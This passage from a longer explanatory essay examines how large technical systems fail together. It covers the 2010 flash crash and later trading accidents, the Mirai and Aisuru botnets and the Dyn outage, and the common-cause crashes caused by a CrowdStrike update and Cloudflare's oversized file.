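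The regulators' staffs concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity when prices are swinging, which seems right. But the loop was responsible for less than it might seem. By the time the price hit bottom, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or some 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, more than twice as fast at over 6,000 a minute, and prices rose the whole time. Buyers had come back, and with enough of them, the program's crude settings did little visible harm.

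### Was one seller big enough?

CME Group (2010) replied to the official findings the day after they came out. It said the order was legitimate and made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-Minis traded that day. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rallying.

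CME had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but its figures are consistent with the regulators' own. The 5% figure also makes sense, because the program aimed at 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share fell when volume was rising quickly. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, the program would make 4.5% of the sales.

Volume is a poor yardstick for the order's size because much of it came from the same contracts being resold. A better comparison is with the trades of long-term buyers and sellers. Between 2:32 and 2:45, traders who were getting out of the market, as opposed to buying and reselling, sold a little over 80,000 contracts net, while those getting in bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 contracts, which was more than two-fifths of that selling and more than the 30,000-contract gap between the two sides. Even an order that is a tiny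 share of a day's trading can exceed what the available buyers want in a given quarter of an hour.

The size of the sale alone did not cause the crash either. In the preceding 12 months, traders had made two other one-day sales in the E-Mini that were at least as large, one of them by the same firm, and neither is known to have caused a crash.

### What the fast traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used confidential records of E-Mini trades that identified the account behind each trade. Of the 15,422 accounts that traded on May 6, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders because these accounts traded very large amounts but held only small positions. Those 16 accounts made up about 29% of the day's volume. The Journal of Finance published a version of the study in 2017.

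The researchers compared May 6 with the three days before it. On all four days, the 16 accounts together rarely held, or owed, more than about 4,000 contracts, and they reduced their holdings at the same average rate, about 0.5% a second. Charts of their holdings looked too similar to tell which day the crash happened. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause it. People who wanted out overwhelmed the market by selling 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute around the low, more than firms that would hold only 4,000 between them could absorb.

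But fast traders did make the crash worse. When only a few contracts remain on offer at the best price, they tend to buy them and then post new orders at the next price. On ordinary days they bought more during seconds when the price was rising and sold more when it was falling, while slower market makers did the opposite. In a calm market, this makes prices change a few milliseconds sooner. In a falling market, it uses up the remaining buyers sooner and pushes the price down another step. The researchers described the slower market makers as getting "run over".

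The market crashed even though its busiest firms behaved much as they did every day, so the finding that those firms did not cause the crash is less comforting than it sounds.

The study's data are secret, and the researchers admit that others will probably never be able to check their results. They could not measure what the fast traders' habits cost everyone else, because the CFTC shut off academic access to the data after the first results appeared. The official account of what set off the crash drew partly on an early version of the study, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

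### The man who pretended to sell

Five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's charges (2015), Sarao had modified an off-the-shelf trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once. As the price moved, the program moved the orders too, keeping them at least three or four steps away from the best price on offer. Other traders could see the orders but were unlikely to fill them.

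Sarao later admitted the conduct. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the court found that he ran the program for more than four hours and 25 minutes on the day of the crash and changed the orders over 81,000 times. Only 81 contracts traded. The program's fake orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of all standing orders to sell E-Minis. He agreed to pay more than $38 million and pleaded guilty to two criminal charges. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he received a year of home detention after giving what prosecutors called extraordinary help in catching other cheats.

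Sarao's admission establishes what he did, but not how much it affected the market. He accepted that he had "contributed" to a lopsided order book, which is a much weaker claim than that he caused a crash. The timing is ambiguous. He canceled the program's orders at 2:40 p.m., a minute before the steepest fall began, but they had been visible for more than two hours while real buyers were deciding whether to stay in the market. Prosecutors alleged that between 1:33 and 2:45 p.m., a period that includes most of the collapse, he also placed 135 other fake orders to sell 188 or 289 contracts each, and canceled all but three before they could trade.

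The prosecution's account is harder to reconcile with how often Sarao used the program. The CFTC itself alleged that he used it on over 400 trading days between 2010 and 2015, but there was only one flash crash of this kind. The program alone therefore can't explain why May 6 was different, though selling pressure that is harmless on most days may still matter when buyers are already leaving.

*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reexamined detailed trading data and supported the regulators' original account, in which a badly executed sale hit a market already under strain. It argued that it was "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash or that he could have foreseen it (quoted in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*).

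Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, had reached a similar view in *Crash Cart* before Sarao was publicly known, writing that there was "no one culprit". That fits the evidence better than any single cause does. Large sales, thin markets and the fast traders' habits had all occurred before without this result. The large sale is the best candidate for the trigger, because of its timing and because it was bigger than the gap between final buyers and sellers, but how far prices fell depended on who was still willing to buy.

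### Crashes that last less than a second

The May 2010 crash doesn't show what machine speed does by itself, because people and programs were both involved throughout and most of the disruption took minutes. If speed is dangerous in its own right, the danger should show up in the much faster market events that end before anybody could notice them.

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for sudden crashes and spikes in American share prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose by the same criteria. They found 18,520 of these events, or about a dozen per trading day. They called them black swans, after Taleb's book, although Taleb used the term for rare events.

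The sizes of the slower events followed a power law, a pattern in which doubling the size always cuts the frequency by the same factor. When Johnson and colleagues included events shorter than about a second, the pattern broke down. The change was complete at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realize she is in checkmate. The researchers concluded that on shorter timescales the market enters an all-machine phase in which people have no influence on prices.

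They also offered a model of why machines on their own would produce so many jumps. N traders watch the last m price movements, each recorded simply as up or down, and pick from a pool of 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. If the pool is larger than the number of traders, few of them follow the same strategy, and their orders largely cancel out. If it is smaller, traders crowd into the same strategies without meaning to and buy or sell together. The typical swing σ (the standard deviation of price changes in the model) is then approximately

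σ ≈ √(N(1 − N/2^(m+1))) when strategies outnumber traders, and

σ ≈ N/√(3 × 2^(m+1)), or up to 1.4 times that, when traders outnumber strategies.

If 1,000 traders look back over 12 price movements, there are 8,192 strategies, and σ is about 30. If they look back over only three, they all share 16 strategies, and σ is between about 144 and 204. Doubling the number of traders in this crowded market would double the swings. The same arithmetic applies to the 1,000 machines that share a flaw.

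Speed enters this model only through an assumption. Johnson and colleagues reason that a program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple, with a short memory, so fast traders have few strategies to choose from. That may be true, but the jumps in the model come from traders crowding into the same few strategies. Slow traders who did this would also produce jumps, while fast traders with varied strategies would not. The price data can't settle the matter because they don't identify the traders, and the researchers acknowledge that other explanations may also fit.

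### One big order and an empty book

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017) tested one of those explanations in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*. If machines were reacting to each other, a typical event should consist of many small orders in quick succession, whereas one very large order should cause most of the movement in a single jump. One such order can satisfy the ten-trade rule by itself, since it may match with ten or more smaller orders waiting on the other side.

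They found 5,529 events in the shares of large American companies during 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%, and in 40–45%, one order moved it far enough to qualify as an event by itself. A person could have placed those orders, and their effect depended on how many other orders were waiting at nearby prices. Apple, whose order book had offers at nearly every price, had nine events in 2008. Goldman Sachs had 124, and its order book had many gaps, so an order of the same size would move the price further.

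This is good evidence that an event does not need a chain of machine reactions. It doesn't show that people placed the large orders, because programs can place them too. The study is also seriously limited by its time stamps, which were accurate only to one second, while the events lasted less than two.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) used data with much finer time stamps, in milliseconds for 2014 and nanoseconds for 2021. The study covered 100 heavily traded American shares in each year, 81 of which appeared in both years. It defined an event as a price change of more than 0.8% in one direction, over more than ten trades and in less than 1.5 seconds. It found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021.

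More than half of this near-tripling came from a single day, January 28, 2021, which had 492 events, 444 of them in the shares of American Airlines. There was a short squeeze that week, when people who had bet against certain shares had to buy them back at rising prices. Over a longer period, the counts come to nearly six events per company per year in 2007–2008, about five in 2014, and about ten in 2021 if American Airlines' events on January 28 are excluded. The studies chose their companies differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they do not look like a steady climb with the rise of automated trading.

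Henrichs and colleagues think thin liquidity explains the events better than machines reacting to each other. The gap between the best price to buy and the best price to sell tended to widen before an event started. The largest jumps came after little trading, whereas a chain reaction should have produced a lot of trading. Many events fell just after the market's main session opened or closed, when traders cancel many standing orders. The general pattern was much the same in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, though programs handled far more of the trading by 2021.

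But they had only the best price on each side, not the full order book, and no record of who placed or canceled an order. This limits their conclusion. Liquidity is thin when traders have withdrawn their orders, and if programs withdrew them in response to other programs, then machine reactions still contributed, but at an earlier stage. Something similar happened on May 6, when market makers' systems shut down because prices were falling. The researchers don't rule out other mechanisms, and say that full order-book data would help.

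Thin order books also explain jumps in single shares better than they explain crashes that spread. Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, looked for sudden jumps in 300 Nasdaq shares between 2017 and 2020 and counted how many shares jumped in the same minute. When only a few did, they were mostly thinly traded, but once the number passed about five, companies such as Apple and Microsoft appeared near the top of the list. These shares seldom jump, but when they do, many others often jump in the same minute. Turiel and Aste suggest that firms which trade many shares at once may pull back from all of them together. This is plausible and resembles what market makers reported in 2010, but a one-minute window can't show which share moved first, and some of the joint jumps may be responses to the same news.

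On this evidence, speed was an aggravating factor in 2010 rather than the main cause. Prices moved too fast for people to find out whether they were real, and individual shares recovered once people had found out. The argument that speed alone causes crashes rests largely on a statistical change at a timescale of about one second and a model that assumes fast traders make similar decisions.

### Later accidents

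The best-known trading accident since then lasted ten times as long as the 2010 plunge. On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital installed new software on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. On that server, the new orders triggered a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The function no longer tracked when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

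The SEC's inquiry, which ended in a $12 million penalty in 2013, found that Knight's systems had sent 97 internal emails about the problem before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the accident, staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then malfunctioned too. The individual trades were far too fast for anybody to stop, but staff had time to intervene in the accident as a whole. As at Three Mile Island, some of their actions made it worse.

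On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order to sell $444 billion. British regulators, who fined the bank £61.6 million two years later, found that its controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the remaining $189 billion through. The trader had been able to dismiss a list of warnings without reading them all. Several European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes.

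It could have been far worse if the program that received the order hadn't been set to spread its sales over the rest of the day. By the time the trader noticed and canceled, the program had sold about $1.4 billion, less than 1% of its order. Waddell & Reed's program had no such setting in 2010 and finished its whole order in 20 minutes.

Cryptocurrency markets had a much larger accident on October 10, 2025, this time prompted by real news, President Trump's threat of new tariffs on China. Many crypto traders bet with borrowed money, and exchanges automatically close a borrower's position when its losses pass a set limit. Closing a losing bet on higher prices means selling, which lowers the price and pushes other borrowers past their limits, much as one node's failure can cause others in Watts's model. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions closed this way within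 a day. Crypto exchanges have no common trading halt, so nothing like Chicago's five-second pause could stop all trading at once.

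## What do botnets show about billions of connected devices?

A botnet, a large set of hijacked devices controlled by one attacker, is closer to what Vinge describes than a stock market is. Trading firms watch their computers closely and lose money when they go wrong, but most of Vinge's embedded processors are in things like cameras and video recorders, which hardly anyone monitors.

A botnet forms when someone finds a weakness that many devices share and writes a program that exploits it automatically. The hijacked devices usually help find more devices to infect. They also stay in contact with a server the attacker controls to receive commands.

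A botnet's operator often orders the infected devices to send traffic to one target all at once. This is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. A website can answer only so many requests per second, and its connection can carry only so much data. When junk traffic reaches either limit, real visitors get slow answers or none. The attacker doesn't have to break into the site, which usually recovers after the junk traffic stops. According to Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters attacks for a large part of the web, 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server or website, and 100 gigabits per second (a thousand times as much) can knock most unprotected data centers offline.

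The branching ratio applies to the infection, which spreads from device to device, but not to the flood of traffic, which starts when one person sends a command that the devices all carry out at once. Hijacked devices such as cameras usually keep working for their owners. The failure happens elsewhere, usually at a website, though hijacked heaters or air conditioners could in principle disturb electricity demand too.

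A botnet can do something no single camera in it could, which sounds a little like Vinge's standard of effectiveness. But it only carries out simple orders, and a person picks the target.

### Mirai's first day

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, was the first botnet of embedded devices to become a well-known threat. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed its growth from seven months of data. They relied mainly on a network telescope, which recorded traffic sent to a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact such addresses, so much of the traffic comes from programs that try addresses at random.

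Mirai's probes were easy to recognize because a number in each one that is normally random always matched the address being probed. The researchers expected to see about 86 such packets by chance and recorded 116.2 billion. The packets came from 55.4 million addresses, but that figure greatly overstates the size of the botnet because internet providers often give the same device a new address. The researchers instead counted how many addresses were actively searching for victims at the start of each hour.

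By that method, 834 devices were searching within the first minute, about 11,000 were infected within ten minutes, and 64,500 were infected after 20 hours. Mirai's early doubling time was about 75 minutes, which is slow for this kind of program; the Blaster worm of 2003 doubled every nine minutes. Even at Mirai's rate, 11,000 devices would have become 64,500 in a little over three hours, so growth must have slowed long before the first day ended. The botnet then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, peaked briefly at 600,000 in late November, and shrank to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

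In principle, people had time to respond, much more than in the flash crash. But no single operator was in charge of these devices, and their owners received no alarm.

Mirai broke into devices by a crude method, guessing from a list of 62 combinations of username and password. This worked because manufacturers had shipped devices with factory-set passwords that many owners had never changed. Mirai's success counts against Vinge's hope that varied software would prevent a complete failure. The list covered routers, cameras, printers and video recorders from dozens of manufacturers. These devices ran many different programs, but they shared a weakness outside their software because their makers had all relied on factory-set passwords.

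Most of the devices were also slow, searching for victims at under 250 bytes per second, about one six-thousandth of the Slammer worm's rate. But in September 2016 they together sent 623 gigabits per second at the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, 35 times the size of the average attack on that site. In a sample of 12,847 addresses from this attack, 96% matched addresses the researchers had seen searching for victims.

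### Why Dyn's failure reached so many sites

On October 21, 2016, devices infected with Mirai attacked Dyn, which provided domain name system (DNS) service for many other companies. A browser uses DNS to look up the numerical address that belongs to a site's name, and it can't find the site without that address. When Dyn's servers stopped responding, people had trouble reaching Twitter, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and many other sites, even though those sites' own computers were working.

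The first wave of the attack on Dyn lasted from about 7:10 to 9:20 a.m. New York time and the second from 11:52 a.m. to 1 p.m., according to eWeek's *Why Massive DNS Attack Didn't Shut Down Internet*. Dyn said it stopped a third wave without any effect on customers. ThousandEyes, a company that measures internet performance from many places, found that at the worst point about 75% of its test locations got no answer from Dyn. Some sites only loosely connected to Dyn were also disrupted, including ThousandEyes' own blog.

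Ordinary computers made the flood worse. Software usually retries a DNS request that gets no answer, and these retries added to the overload, according to Dyn's own account, which a forum reproduced as *Dyn.com Attack Analysis (21st October)*. Suppose three-quarters of requests go unanswered and software retries up to three times. Each original request then produces an average of 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³, or about 2.7, requests, so legitimate traffic nearly triples while the servers are already overloaded. Once an attack starts this feedback loop, it can continue without further malicious traffic.

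Retries may also explain why Dyn's estimates fell so much. Dyn first reported tens of millions of addresses, but within days it estimated that about 100,000 devices had attacked, according to Dark Reading's *DDoS On Dyn Used Malicious TCP, UDP Traffic* (2016). Antonakakis and colleagues matched only 71% of the attacking addresses to Mirai, so other machines may have taken part.

Dyn's customers had a sensible reason to depend on it. Red Button, a company that sells protection against DDoS attacks, writes that many organizations used to run their own DNS servers and switched to outside suppliers partly because they could not withstand such attacks alone. A specialist handles the attacks better, so the switch probably gave each company fewer outages. But if the specialist fails, all its customers go down at once, which is a common-cause failure.

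Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming companies and disrupted Dyn's other customers by accident. The Dyn addresses under attack all belonged to servers that handled domain names for Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet attacked Xbox and other gaming services that day.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

In May 2025, a flood of 6.3 terabits per second hit Krebs's site, KrebsOnSecurity, ten times the size of Mirai's attack on it. The site described the attack as an apparent test of a new botnet, later known as Aisuru. Cloudflare blocked a flood of 7.3 terabits per second the same month, then the largest on record, according to its *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*.

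Larger attacks soon broke that record. In the fall Cloudflare blocked an Aisuru attack that reached 29.7 terabits per second and lasted 69 seconds, The Hacker News (2025) reported. In November an attack by Aisuru and a related botnet, Kimwolf, reached 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in reporting big numbers, but other companies have also reported very large attacks. TechRadar's *This DDoS group just smashed the previous record with a 29.7 Tbps* mentions one of 15.72 terabits per second against Microsoft's cloud.

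Cloudflare estimated that Aisuru had between one and four million machines. Besides embedded devices such as cameras and routers, Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) lists rented cloud computers and security equipment such as firewalls. Kimwolf spread to more than two million devices, many of them unofficial Android TV boxes. It could also search an owner's home network for more devices to infect, so being behind a router was no longer enough to protect a digital photo frame.

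If all of Aisuru's machines took part in the 29.7-terabit attack, each sent roughly 7 to 30 megabits per second on average. The same calculation for Mirai's 2016 attack on Krebs gives 2 or 3 megabits per second. The botnets therefore grew both by taking over more machines and by taking over machines with faster connections. Those faster connections are a side effect of better internet service, which nobody would want to reverse.

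The known damage is small for floods of this size. Cloudflare's systems blocked both record attacks automatically, and the company did not name the target of the 69-second one. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) mentions victims who lost tens of thousands of dollars. Two months later, the department put some victims' losses from Kimwolf at more than $1 million (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Victims have reasons to keep quiet, so the true losses may be higher. According to Cloudflare, a short flood can also cause dropped connections and application timeouts for hours or days afterward.

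By October 2025 most of Aisuru's traffic came from devices on American internet providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, which made it harder to limit collateral damage, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Cloudflare (2025) also describes disruption at providers that were not the target of an attack. Providers build their networks mainly to deliver data to homes, and may struggle when thousands of homes send data out at full speed.

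The size of an attack is a poor predictor of the harm it does. About 100,000 devices disrupted much of the American web in 2016 because they attacked a supplier that many sites shared. Nobody has reported comparable disruption from either of the record floods, which targeted a network that could absorb them.

### Why the devices stay insecure

The Mirai botnet made the danger of factory-set passwords widely known in 2016, but millions of devices were still easy to hijack nine years later. This is most likely because the people who could fix the devices don't suffer the harm that comes from leaving them insecure.

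Suppose two million devices take part in an attack that costs the victim $1 million. Each device's share of the damage is 50 cents, and its owner pays none of it. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on somebody outside the sale. An owner who secures one camera shrinks the attack by one part in two million, too little for the victim to notice. The manufacturer also has little incentive to make the camera secure. Buyers can compare price and picture quality, but they can't see whether a camera is secure, so a company that spends more on security has trouble charging for it unless a law or a trusted label makes its rivals do the same.

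Owners often couldn't secure their devices even if they wanted to. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that many of these devices have no screen, no automatic updates and no way for the manufacturer to contact the buyer. Old products also stay in use for years. After the attack on Dyn, a Chinese camera maker said its products from before September 2015 were vulnerable because they ran older software, according to Channel Futures' *Dyn*. The newer software helped people who bought new cameras but didn't protect the cameras already installed.

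By contrast, Deutsche Telekom acted quickly when an infection hurt its own customers. In late November 2016, a new version of Mirai began exploiting a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage home routers remotely. The botnet grew to its peak of 600,000 devices, and Deutsche Telekom customers suffered an outage, one of the rare cases in which infected devices stopped working for their owners. The company repaired its routers through automatic updates, and by December 10 the European networks that had suddenly appeared among the most infected had dropped back down the list. This is only one case, and Deutsche Telekom had unusually good means of fixing the problem, but it suggests that companies can make repairs quickly when they have both a reason and a way to do so.

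Criminals have a good reason to look after a hijacked device. Mirai removed rival programs from the devices it infected and closed the openings it had used to get in. By October 2025, Aisuru's operators were renting out hundreds of thousands of devices as proxies, which make a customer's traffic look as if it comes from an ordinary home. This was a steadier business than flooding targets with traffic, and it works best if the devices' owners never notice. According to KrebsOnSecurity, much of the demand for such proxies came from people collecting data for AI projects.

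Some devices are already infected when they are sold. In November 2026 Google and other companies dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes that came with malware installed, KrebsOnSecurity reported.

### Have defenses kept up?

A botnet depends on commands from servers, so police can stop it by seizing those servers, without touching the infected devices. On March 19, 2026, US authorities seized servers used by Aisuru, Kimwolf and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canada and Germany targeted the people suspected of running them. Together, the four botnets had hijacked more than three million devices and issued over 300,000 attack commands. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man whom US prosecutors accuse of operating Kimwolf.

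The effect of the seizures is hard to judge. Cloudflare blocked 130 floods above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the police action may explain the latest drop. But the number rose sixfold in the three months right after the seizures, so any effect was delayed, and the third quarter still had nearly twice as many floods as the first. New botnets also replace old ones, because the devices remain as insecure as before. Traffic that Cloudflare classes as Mirai reached 57 petabytes in August 2026, ten years after Mirai first appeared. That was about a fifth of all the flood traffic Cloudflare blocked that quarter.

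Reports disagree on how botnet attacks are changing. In *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, Woollacott (2026) reported in September that attacks might be getting fewer but more intense, partly because of hijacked cloud servers. Cloudflare's third-quarter figures show three times as many attacks as a year earlier, but fewer giant ones. A company can count only the attacks that reach its own network, so neither source covers the whole internet.

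Defenders have had clearer success with capacity. The record attack of November 2025 was about fifty times the size of Mirai's attack on Krebs, but only about 6% of the 500 terabits per second that Cloudflare says its network can carry. This comparison slightly overstates the defense, because the capacity is spread over more than 330 cities and an attack may not be spread the same way. Detection has also become automatic, which is necessary because most attacks are short. In the third quarter of 2026, 96% of the floods Cloudflare blocked ended in under ten minutes, often before a person could have read the alert.

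A website without such protection is much more vulnerable. About 98% of those floods stayed below one gigabit per second, far smaller than the records but more than enough to take down an ordinary site. Renting part of Aisuru cost a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

A site's owner can defend against a flood by moving behind one of the few networks large enough to absorb it. Many already have, and Cloudflare alone says it protects more than 20% of the web. Dyn's customers made the same choice for much the same reason, and it worked well until Dyn itself went down.

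## How did the CrowdStrike update and later cloud failures spread so far?

On July 19, 2024, about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed when they used an update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, that was meant to help detect intruders. Unlike the Dyn outage, this failure did not result from an attack, and it stopped far more computers than Mirai ever hijacked. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and technicians spent days repairing machines one by one.

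Companies that buy CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, leave their defense to a specialist, as websites do when they move behind Cloudflare. Falcon puts a program called a sensor on each computer to look for suspicious behavior. CrowdStrike sends the sensor new detection rules, often several times a day.

### The 21st field

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature whose definition listed 21 input fields, while the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The company had added the feature to the sensor in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages.

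The rules had 21 fields, but the sensor had only 20 values to check against them. This did no harm for five months because CrowdStrike's early rules all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor didn't have to look at the value. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read the 21st value from the list of 20 and read whatever lay beyond the end of the list in the computer's memory.

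A mistake like this usually crashes only the program that contains it. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because that is the best place to monitor everything else. When kernel code reads an invalid address, Windows stops the whole machine.

CrowdStrike tested the feature with 12 automated test cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, and a stress test, which the feature passed. A separate program checked each new rule before release, but it compared the rules with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and not with the code. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) adds that the company sent customers four earlier updates of this kind in March and April, and all of them worked. These checks added little to one another because they all missed the same flaw. The four successful updates may have made matters worse by giving everyone a reason to trust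 the fifth.

The crash would not have happened if the sensor had checked that a 21st value existed before reading it. CrowdStrike added that check on July 25.

### Minutes to spread, days to repair

CrowdStrike put new versions of the sensor's code through long tests, including Microsoft's certification program, and let customers stay a version or two behind. It treated rules as configuration data, so it sent them to everyone at once, without a staged rollout. In a staged rollout, a few machines get an update first, and the rest get it only if those keep working. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for its rules and lets customers decide when to accept them.

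CrowdStrike released updates quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and a rule that arrives a week late may be useless. But a system that can deliver rules to millions of machines within minutes can deliver a faulty one just as fast. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file 78 minutes after releasing it. If all 8.5 million machines received it in that time, it reached an average of about 109,000 a minute. Computers that were switched off or offline for those 78 minutes did not receive it.

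Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, because it was still on their disks. Falcon's driver loads early in startup so that malicious software can't run first. A crashed machine restarted, loaded the file and crashed again, usually before it could connect to CrowdStrike and download the corrected version. A few managed to download it after many restarts. For most, somebody had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a recovery key, and some administrators found that their keys were on servers that had crashed too.

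Deleting a file is easy, but it had to be done on 8.5 million machines. At 15 minutes each, that comes to more than two million hours of work, or about a thousand years for one full-time technician. CrowdStrike reported that the number of Windows sensors online on July 29 was about 99% of the number before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete by then. But the figure covers all CrowdStrike Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, so it doesn't show how long a typical crashed machine was out of use.

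### A common cause, then a cascade

The machines themselves failed from a common cause, the CrowdStrike update, although many news reports described the event as a cascade. In a cascade, if one of the failed parts had kept working, some of the later failures would not have happened. But if one laptop in an office had not received the update, every other computer in the building would still have crashed, because the fault did not spread from one computer to another.

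The cascade came afterward, among the organizations and people who depended on those machines. Delta Air Lines, the clearest case, canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other big American airlines recovered much sooner. Its chief executive said its crew-tracking tool couldn't process the huge number of changes the shutdown had caused. Each canceled flight left pilots and cabin crew in the wrong city, which put later flights at risk even after the computers were working again. Delta blamed CrowdStrike and sued it, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's own systems and slow response. Both sides may be partly right, since the update caused Delta's shutdown and the state of its systems may explain its slow recovery.

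Hospitals were also disrupted, though less severely. The large Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham canceled all non-urgent appointments and procedures for the day. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who monitored hospital networks from outside, later reported disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. CrowdStrike rejected the study, partly because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software. That is a fair objection to the exact number, especially since Microsoft's cloud had a separate outage at about the same time.

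Estimates of the cost vary with which losses are included. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, put direct losses at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The risk-modeling firm CyberCube estimated that insurers worldwide would pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Delta put its own loss at about $500 million. Parametrix and CyberCube sell products related to this kind of risk, and Delta was preparing to seek compensation, so none of them had much reason to underestimate the losses.

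Microsoft estimated that less than 1% of all Windows computers crashed. In one respect, this supports Vinge's hope that varied software would prevent a complete failure, since the other Windows machines kept working, as did CrowdStrike customers' Apple and Linux computers. But the crashes were concentrated at airlines, banks and hospitals, because large organizations with a lot to protect are the ones that buy expensive security software. Their reliance on the same software made them a monoculture, though a small one.

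Most of these machines were also ordinary computers, not the embedded processors of a digital Gaia. The failures affected the physical world mainly because people could not do their work without these computers.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

On November 18, 2025, a similar failure stopped much of the traffic through Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

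One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine learning model to estimate how likely it is that a visitor is a program and not a person. The model uses a list of about 60 features, or traits of a request. Cloudflare regenerates this list every five minutes and sends it to its whole network because people who run malicious bots change tactics quickly. CrowdStrike sent out its rules quickly for the same reason.

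That morning an engineer's change to a database's permissions made a second set of tables visible to the program that builds the list. The program did not filter them out, so the new list contained many duplicates and more than 200 features. To save time, Cloudflare's software set aside memory for only 200. When the longer list arrived, the newer version of the software that handles web traffic hit the limit and crashed, and visitors saw error pages. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on tests from outside the company, dates the first failures to about 11:30 UTC and finds that a significant share of the services it monitored were failing within minutes.

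Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, one part of the database at a time, which made the failure harder to diagnose. Whether a new list was good or bad depended on which part of the database produced it, so for a while the network recovered and failed again as good and bad lists went out. Faulty software rarely behaves like that, but an attack might. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time. Some engineers worried that the Aisuru botnet had come back. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they spent much of the first two hours on the wrong problem.

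Rolling out the change gradually also did little to limit the damage. A staged rollout contains a fault only if its effects stay within the part that has been updated. Here, only part of the database had the new permissions, but any bad list it produced went to every server.

Running two versions of the software gave partial protection here. Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older version of its traffic software to a newer one, and both took in the same file containing the oversized list. The older version didn't crash, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, which marked real people as bots. Sites that blocked low scores turned those people away, while sites that didn't use the scores were unaffected.

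Other Cloudflare products failed because they relied on the broken software. One was the test on Cloudflare's login page that checks whether a visitor is human. As a result, most customers couldn't log in to change their settings, for example to route their traffic around Cloudflare until the problem was fixed.

Once Cloudflare's engineers had found the cause, they stopped the automatic updates, restored an older list and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the failures began, and everything worked by 17:06. Cloudflare owned its servers and could still reach them. CrowdStrike's fault was no more complicated, but its repair took days because the crashed machines belonged to thousands of different owners and couldn't receive a correction. How long a common-cause failure lasts seems to depend less on the fault than on whether the failed machines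 can still receive corrections.

### Two programs and one address

A month before Cloudflare's outage, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest seller of cloud computing, had a failure that lasted over 14 hours. It began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, in Northern Virginia, one of AWS's data center regions. One address went missing, and the services that depended on it failed one after another, with no faulty file sent out to millions of machines.

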